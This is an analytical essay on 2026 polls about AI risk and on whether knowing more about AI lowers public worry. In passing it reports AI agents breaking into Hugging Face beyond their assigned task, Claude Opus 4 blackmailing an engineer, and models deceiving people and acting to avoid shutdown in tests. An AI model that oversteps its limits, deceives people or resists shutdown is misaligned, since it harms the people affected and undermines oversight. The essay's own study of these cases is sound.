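The September warnings were largely about AI escaping human control. But when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

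Concrete dangers also ranked above extinction in the ABC poll. The largest share of people (73%) rated AI hacking into secure computer systems as a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%). The Hugging Face break-in, a well-documented case of the top-ranked danger, had happened three months earlier. This fits the view that people respond to evidence, but the poll has no results from before July, so it can't show whether the break-in put hacking at the top.

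About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said the same about protecting workers. People can worry less about loss of control than about concrete dangers such as misuse and still want the government to prevent both.

People's answers about what to do depend just as much on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that developers should pause AI, while 31% wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% preferred a slowdown and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the question had offered one.

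### Distrust of AI executives

Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot.

Most people who distrust AI leaders apparently don't dismiss their warnings as marketing. Only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought the leaders were using the warnings as a marketing stunt. If that share also held in Quinnipiac's sample, where 74% distrusted the leaders, then at least 48% of Americans (74% minus 26%) distrusted them but didn't see the warnings as marketing.

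Three-quarters of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. These people may see a warning from inside the industry as another reason for outsiders to supervise it.

The polls don't show that the warnings caused the distrust. Kasperson and colleagues' idea of signal value predicts that Coxon's resignation would make people trust AI companies less, but testing that would require a poll that asked the same question about trust before he resigned. People also have other reasons to distrust AI executives, such as job losses and the noise and electricity bills that come with data centres.

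### Britain and Russia

British polls include a clearer case of worry rising with the news. YouGov repeatedly asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016 only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden jump that year, after six years of tracking. Between the surveys, ChatGPT had come out and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction. The jump could be a response to the warnings, to using or hearing about ChatGPT, or to both.

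Public attention to extinction did not keep rising. YouGov surveyed Britons again in November 2023, when the government held its AI safety summit, and reported the results in *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. Despite headlines about the end of humanity, only 18% said that risks to human survival were their first thought about AI. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. The figures were essentially the same as in an earlier survey.

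Worry was already widespread before 2026 when pollsters asked about it directly. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

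YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the warnings of September 2026. The increase may have begun earlier, though, and "the impact of AI" covers much more than extinction. The American surveys on jobs had been recording rising worry for at least a year.

After the warnings, from 3 to 6 November, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), whose headline says most Russians consider the threat real, put the share who thought the fears justified at more than 60%. The detailed figures add up to 59%, with 18% answering "definitely" and 41% "rather". Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated.

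Young Russians were the least worried. Among those under 30, 49% called the fears justified, compared with 68% of people over 60. In the AP-NORC poll, young Americans were more likely than older ones to think AI was developing too fast. The questions differed, but the opposite age patterns are a reason not to treat American opinion as typical. A single survey can't show whether the September news changed anyone's mind in Russia.

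### Whether people who follow the news worry more

A single survey could show that people who followed the September news were more worried than people who missed it, but not why. The news might have worried them, or people who were already worried might have sought it out. A third factor, such as working in an office that is replacing staff with software, may also lead people both to worry and to read about AI.

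Interviewing the same people twice helps. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, they asked whether respondents supported developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Their main model, in simplified form, was:

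support in autumn = 0.48 × support in March + 0.10 × how often the person followed technology news + adjustments for politics, education, age and other factors

Because the model includes support in March, it compares people who started with the same attitude. Those who followed technology news almost every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable than similar people who rarely followed it. This is consistent with the news coverage at the time, which was mostly positive. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of it presented AI as social progress, while 33% presented it as a Pandora's box, a source of dangers that escape control.

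This is better evidence than a single survey because an attitude in autumn can't cause someone to read the news in March. It doesn't rule out other causes. Someone with a growing interest in computers might read technology news in spring and like AI more by autumn for reasons unrelated to the articles. Three questions also measure an attitude imperfectly, so some of the difference that already existed between readers and non-readers in March could later look like change.

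In a second model, the link with following technology news was almost absent among people who rarely watched science fiction or talked about technology, and stronger among people who did either more often. This might mean that people need films or conversations to make sense of the news, but letting the link vary in this way barely improved the model's predictions.

If the amount of positive and negative coverage shapes attitudes, people who follow AI news closely should have become less favourable towards AI since ChatGPT's release, when American coverage turned more negative. Repeating the panel would test this. The 2020 results give one reason to doubt that coverage has this effect. When Brewer and colleagues asked what first came to mind about AI, 13% of respondents mentioned a danger and only 9% mentioned progress, even though the news featured progress more often than danger. Fifty-six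 people brought up AI taking over or ending the world, and 35 mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet.

Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. People who perceived more hallucinations tended to perceive more media hype about AI. Those who perceived more hype tended to have a stronger sense of risk and a greater intention to share information, but they did not tend to make more effort to check what was true.

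That pattern resembles Kasperson and colleagues' amplification stations, since worried users may pass a signal on without verifying it. But Yao and Xi measured associations between people's perceptions, so the causal order could be different. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may notice more of its mistakes and more of the alarming stories. The survey also measured how much hype people perceived, which may differ from how much they saw.

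Respondents were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while 49% thought it was bad for them personally. CBS News similarly found that more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, even though respondents tended to expect fewer jobs overall. News coverage could explain some of the difference, because people know their own lives from experience but learn about the rest of society partly through the news. Concern for others could also explain some of it, since people with secure jobs may reasonably worry about those whose jobs are less secure.

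### Why opinion moved so little

Worry may have had little room to rise on some questions. If about three-quarters of the public are already concerned, the rest may be people whom no warning would persuade. If Quinnipiac's 73% or the 75% in Britain stays flat in later surveys, this ceiling could be the reason. But it can't explain why only 39% of Americans called AI's effect on society negative, or why the share of voters who feared for humankind stayed near 62%.

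Broad answer categories can hide a change in worry even when there is still room for responses to rise. A person whose estimate of the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 18% may answer "somewhat concerned" both times. An increase in the share answering "very concerned", which was 38% in the Quinnipiac poll, would be easier to detect. Asking for a probability would be better still, although many people find such questions hard.

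Earlier exposure is a more convincing explanation. People in 2026 had been hearing that AI might destroy humanity since at least 2023, and from films for much longer, so Coxon and Amodei were repeating a familiar message. The British figures fit this explanation, since the number of people naming AI as a likely cause of extinction jumped when the warnings were newer. The results from the Harvard talk also fit, since newcomers to the arguments changed their views most. But even a familiar message should have some effect if it comes from a better-informed source, and Coxon had worked at a leading lab.

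Many people may also have opinions about extinction that they seldom think about. In Jain's poll, taken before the September warnings, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but nearly all of them (25% of voters) didn't rank it among their two most important issues. People who fully accepted that forecast would presumably give it a higher priority, unless they thought extinction was distant or believed politicians could do nothing about it.

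Shallow opinions help explain why wording matters so much, but they explain the stability of the results less well. If people answer with whatever comes to mind, a month of alarming news should have made worried answers more common. Individual answers may have changed in both directions without changing the overall result. In the panel that Brewer and colleagues studied, a one-point gap in favourability between similar people in March had shrunk to about half a point by the autumn, yet the group's average rose by just 0.09 points. Polls that question new people each time can't detect this kind of movement.

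The remaining explanation is that news stories have only small effects. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the September news had the same effect on the 69% who followed it, and answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the share of all adults above a cut-off near the middle of the scale would rise by 5 or 6 percentage points. The expected rise in a real poll is smaller because most people had already seen similar warnings and the effect might fade within days.

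The three-point change in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is consistent with an effect of that size or with no effect. A jump of 15 or 20 points would have been unmistakable, but none of the repeated national questions showed one after the September warnings.

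## Tests of knowledge: what people understand about AI and whether it changes their worry

One explanation for public alarm about AI is that people lack knowledge about it. Researchers call this the deficit model, and it predicts that people would worry less about a technology if they knew more about it. Testing it requires comparing what people know with how worried they are, but most opinion polls don't measure knowledge.

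### What a language model does

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. To train the model, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. When someone asks a question, the model produces the first token of a reply, adds it to the text, and runs again on everything so far to choose the next one. It continues until it produces a token that marks the end, as *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) explains. People or other programs also rate the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the numbers to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. This further training helps turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions and refuses some requests.

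A chatbot's model does not look up answers in a stored file. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about chatbots, explains that any lookup, such as a web search, happens outside the model, and that the model's reply may not match what the search found. A chatbot's "memory" also works outside the model. According to a quiz in *PatchLens* (2026), the app adds text from past conversations to the input, and the model stays the same.

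### What people think happens when a chatbot answers

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked what AI is doing when it responds, only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person writes each reply.

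The 28% who answered correctly is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices. But people weren't choosing at random, since they chose the database over seven times as often as the hidden person. Many seem to have a definite but mistaken idea of how chatbots work. Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct it, because only 27% of regular users answered correctly.

In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), some ChatGPT users described it as searching the internet or a database by keyword, some expected it to rely on written rules or human involvement, and others treated the process as magic.

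Some of the wrong answers are partly true. Many chatbots can now search the web, so someone who has seen a chatbot do this has a reason to say it looks things up. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said it read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer does not describe the main training, but developers do pay people to write and grade sample answers for the later stage.

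Mishra is concerned that people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database will trust it too much, because they take its answers for verified facts. The same mistake might also make warnings about loss of control seem absurd, since a database can't break out of a test. A person who thinks programmers write the chatbot's rules might assume that someone programmed Claude Opus 4 to blackmail an engineer. These mistakes could reduce worry as easily as increase it. Mishra didn't compare people's answers with their worry, but the full dataset is public, so someone else could.

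People may also have different technologies in mind when they answer questions about "AI". In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), the first technology that came to mind was most often chatbots, named by about three in ten adults.

### Knowing the word and knowing the fact

A model that predicts plausible text will sometimes produce a confident but false statement, which specialists call a hallucination. In the Searchlight survey, 51% chose the correct meaning, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concluded that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

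A survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggests that many of these people know AI can give false answers, even if they don't know the term "hallucinating". For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 40% said they knew what it means to say AI is hallucinating. But 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 68% rejected the claim that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet. Just over half had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

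Still, only 51% rejected the statement that AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written. Most of the rest were neutral, and 18% agreed. The difference between 40% and 74% is a reason to be careful with knowledge tests, because a quiz full of technical terms partly measures education and vocabulary. If well-educated people also worry less for some other reason, such a quiz will make it look as though understanding AI had reduced their worry.

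Some questions about AI have no clear correct answer. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. OpenAI's agents had instructions to solve hacking tasks when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody told them to attack another company. This contradicts the statement if "tell" means asking for a specific action, but arguably not if it includes assigning the task that led to the action.

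### Whether people think AI has feelings

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive or feel things from a single point of view, as people do when they see a colour or feel pain. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had it at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%.

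Most people don't believe that today's AI has feelings. The public was no more inclined than researchers to expect conscious machines in the future. The median estimate of the chance that AI will have experiences by 2100 was 60% among the public and 70% among researchers. The public also gave a higher chance that AI will never have experiences (a median of 25%, against 10%).

The public and researchers differed more over which tasks would require an AI to have feelings. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. The survey included no ability that a majority of researchers thought required it. Someone who shares the public's view and sees a chatbot write a good novel would have to conclude that the chatbot has feelings or that the novel isn't really good. The public's view could also affect worry, since 59% of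 the public thought an AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than one without it.

### Knowledge that people have and knowledge they claim

Researchers measure knowledge of AI with tests, self-ratings or practical projects, according to a review cited in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). For *LLMs for health* (2026), people rated their own ability at 18 tasks, such as recognising whether an application uses AI, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an "AI literacy" score. The ratings were extremely consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum), meaning that people who rated themselves highly on one task tended to do so on the others. Consistently overconfident people would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

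Self-reported exposure is no better a measure of understanding. In August 2025, the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker, Wave 3* (2025) reported that nearly half of Americans said they had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI, up from just over a third a year earlier. Most respondents to the Searchlight survey, conducted the same month, got the basic mechanism wrong.

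A poll in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The institute campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. Its pollsters asked 2,000 Americans which of various things AI can already do and scored the answers out of 16. They rated 24% of people's knowledge as high (12 or more correct), 61% as moderate and 15% as low (7 or fewer). They also asked people to rate their own knowledge.

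The ratings bore little relation to the scores. Of the high scorers, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI, slightly more than among moderate scorers (42%) or low scorers (35%). People who called themselves advanced or expert resembled the low scorers in some of their expectations:

| Belief | High scorers | Low scorers | Self-rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something will prevent the development of AI as good as human experts | 8% | 26% | 25% |
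| Something will prevent the development of superhuman AI | 15% | 31% | 36% |

The two groups also had similar views on policy. Among self-rated experts, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of low scorers. The test scores suggest that knowledge makes people less relaxed about AI, but a researcher who relied on self-ratings could conclude the opposite from this poll.

Some of the self-rated experts may be actual experts. People who work in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development (52%), and they presumably know things that a 16-question quiz doesn't cover. But they also earn their living from the technology, so their support may not be a result of what they know.

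### Whether people who know more worry less

The most detailed evidence comes from marketing research. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it. One of their studies gave 1,000 people a 17-question test, then asked about their fear of AI, its abilities and their openness to using it. The published coefficients allow a comparison between two people whose scores differ by five correct answers:

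| Rating on a seven-point scale | Difference for the person with five more correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | 0.45 lower |
| Belief that AI seems magical | 0.65 lower |
| Awe at AI | 0.70 lower |
| Belief that AI can do tasks such as writing a news article | 0.35 higher |
| Openness to AI products and services | 0.20 lower |

As the deficit model predicts, people who knew less about AI were more afraid that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete or take away their humanity. The model also implies that knowledge should make people more accepting, but the better informed were slightly less open to AI products. The 36 executives whom Tully and colleagues surveyed at a European insurance company seemed to expect the opposite, since they all said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

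People who knew less about AI were both more afraid of it and more in awe of it. They were more credulous about how AI works, which seemed like magic to them, but not about what it can do, since they rated its abilities lower. Some of these people were probably underestimating AI, because the tasks they rated included composing a song, recommending music and driving a car, all of which it could already do to some extent.

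Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic explains the openness, because people are drawn to things that amaze them. They found the link between low knowledge and openness in several other groups, including 234 students deciding whether to use a chatbot for assignments and a representative sample of 1,006 Americans. In the representative sample, the sense of magic accounted for about a tenth to a third of the link, judging by the published figures. The link reversed when tasks didn't seem to need human qualities such as humour or feeling, with people who knew more about AI being more willing to let it do the work.

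Part of the pattern may arise because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see. In the study of 1,000 people, the questions about magic and awe used agreement scales, and those about fear asked how far people endorsed alarming statements. Careless respondents who scored badly on the test and endorsed everything would seem ignorant, frightened and awestruck. But this can't easily explain why low scorers rated AI as less capable, and the researchers had excluded people who failed a simple attention check.

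The link with fear is also weak. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.11, so test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear. Even if the link exists entirely because ignorance causes fear, teaching everyone about AI would leave most of the disagreement about its dangers.

### Evidence against the deficit model

In the Future of Life Institute poll, by contrast, 79% of people who scored high on knowledge of AI called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers also saw more benefit in some uses of AI, with 91% calling cures for diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers.

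Treating this as evidence that knowledge increases worry has two problems. The pollsters counted people as knowledgeable if they said AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Models have done both in tests, but someone who believes this already has a reason to worry, so the score partly measures worry itself. The question about extinction was also confusing, because people had to express concern by saying that something bad was a "good reason not to" build AI. Low scorers may have misread it more often, which would explain why only about half of them chose the worried answer for nearly every risk on the list.

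Other research also counts against the deficit model. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT, had more education or were more interested in politics saw AI as riskier. In the Wisconsin survey, about 48% of people at every level of education rated AI as highly risky for society. Graduates were more likely to expect AI to be highly beneficial, at 28% compared with 21% of people with no more than a high school education.

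| Study | Measure of knowledge | People who scored higher were |
|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | 17-question test | Slightly less afraid |
| Future of Life Institute | Quiz on what AI can already do | More likely to see extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI |
| Lee and colleagues | Knowledge about ChatGPT | More likely to see AI as risky |
| Eom and colleagues | Level of education, a rough substitute | About equally likely to see a high risk |

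The deficit model does not hold in general, because whether knowledge raises or lowers worry depends on what researchers count as knowledge and what they count as worry. For example, learning that a chatbot only predicts words can make someone less afraid that it hates people, and learning that such a program has hacked a company can make them more afraid of what it might do.

If news coverage mainly inflated fear, as one of the three readings holds, people who know more about AI should worry less. Only Tully and colleagues found this, and the effect was small. If coverage mainly oversold AI products, as another reading holds, people who know more should be less impressed. They were less awestruck but had a higher opinion of AI's abilities, which only half supports that prediction.

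### Use, trust and values

Factors other than knowledge also distinguish worried people from calm ones. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, surveyed a large sample of Americans and found that concern about AI was related to whether people had used a program such as ChatGPT, how much they trusted science in general, their gender, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation.

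Using AI is different from understanding it, as the Searchlight results for regular users showed. Use may still reduce worry, because a chatbot that helps with a tax form can come to seem ordinary. But people who already like AI are also more likely to try it, so a single survey can't show whether using it reduces worry.

The Wisconsin survey's researchers grouped people by how much they accepted science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Of those with the most confidence in science, 37% expected AI to be highly beneficial for society, compared with 18% of those with the least. The difference for risk was much smaller, at 48% and 53%. The link with benefits arises partly because the measure of confidence includes the belief that science and technology are good for society. Walter, Ophir and colleagues found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*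 (2025) that people can think well of scientists in general but less well of AI scientists.

A preference for precaution is a value, so no fact about language models can show that it is mistaken. Two people could agree on how a model works and how likely it is to cause harm, but still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

### How experts compare with the public

Experts are an obvious group for testing whether knowledge reduces worry. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI researchers from several countries to rate short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. Each person saw 15 of 71 statements. The averages, on a scale from −100 to 100, were:

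| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value (negative to positive) | −4 | −20 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and expected more of the developments to happen. In forming an overall judgement, they also gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave benefit about twice as much. So the two groups would have reached somewhat different conclusions even if they had agreed on every risk and benefit.

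Members of the public rated AI as more likely to destroy humanity and to escape human control than experts did. Experts rated it as more likely to improve people's health but also more likely to favour certain groups, so they weren't more optimistic on every question.

A 2024 Pew Research Center survey also found a wide gap in the United States, where 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (reported by The Next Web, 2026).

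These comparisons fit the deficit model, but knowledge may not be the cause. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and that career gives them professional and financial reasons to think well of it. Brauner and colleagues also recruited their experts through personal contacts and emails to published authors. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and many of the rest called themselves "well-informed".

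### Why experts can't settle how much worry is too much

Judging whether the public worries too much about AI requires a standard. Nobody can check the probability that AI will cause human extinction the way they can check whether chatbots make things up, so people use what experts believe as the standard.

In 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and this is the figure usually cited. But a median doesn't show how widely estimates vary. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI already had subjective experience, but the mean was 12% because a minority gave very high estimates. Since specialists can disagree this much about systems that exist today, it's unsurprising that they also disagree about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

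It is also unclear which experts to ask. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at predicting how companies, governments and criminals will use it. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. Averaging researchers' estimates wouldn't resolve their disagreement, and the average would depend on whom the survey included.

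Even if everyone accepted the 5% estimate, most worried people wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because people can reasonably worry about an unlikely disaster. The 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may hold views consistent with the median expert's.

Expert opinion is more useful for judging extreme answers. The 17% in the Politico poll who said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity gave a far higher probability than the median researcher, and anyone who says the chance is zero gives a lower one. Either group could be right, but it would need a good reason to reject what most researchers think.

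### What better explanations achieve

If misunderstanding causes some of the worry about AI, a good explanation should reduce it. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has tested short definitions of AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research from 2022 to 2024, including a pilot survey of 250 people. Participants first defined AI in their own words. Some described it as a computation or a human creation, while others said it mimics human intelligence or is a sentient, autonomous being.

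Participants then rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions of AI and rated the statements again. The two most effective definitions both improved people's understanding that AI detects patterns and reduced their focus on AI as sentient or conscious. One called AI "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and the other said that AI can find such patterns "but does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

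The effect of the first definition is more interesting because it didn't mention consciousness, while the second told readers the answer. But the pilot had no group that answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. Only about 50 people read each version, and just 21% of participants said their understanding had changed.

The FrameWorks researchers also treated "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception. But the median AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought it 70% likely that conscious AI would exist by 2100, so a definition that persuades people AI can never be conscious would move them away from expert opinion. Defining AI as something that finds patterns also leaves out agents that write programs and act on other computers, which were the subject of the most alarming news of 2026.

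Other research suggests that the way AI is presented affects what people believe about its mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effect its title describes, and its materials included a video explaining next-word prediction. Individual phrases seem to matter less, since Hou and colleagues found that human-like language in a calm explanation had little immediate effect.

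None of these studies shows that a better explanation of how AI works reduces worry. FrameWorks found changes in understanding and in beliefs about sentience. Its first large experiment, with 1,557 adults, compared people who read a definition with people who read nothing. That is the right design for testing whether an explanation affects worry, but the questionnaire covered bias, policies, misconceptions and confidence that society could fix the problem, with no direct question about fear of AI.

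Tully and colleagues warned that making AI less mysterious might reduce its appeal, and they repeated the warning in their summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025). Their main studies didn't test this either, because they measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything.

Hou and colleagues may already have some of the data needed to test the effect on worry, because their participants said whether AI was good for society both before and after reading a neutral explanation. Comparing the two answers would show whether opinion changed, but a group that read about an unrelated subject would be needed to show that the explanation caused the change. Unlike a neutral explanation, the arguments for catastrophe are meant to persuade, and reading them made people more pessimistic. At Harvard, the effect was smaller among people who already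 knew those arguments than among newcomers.
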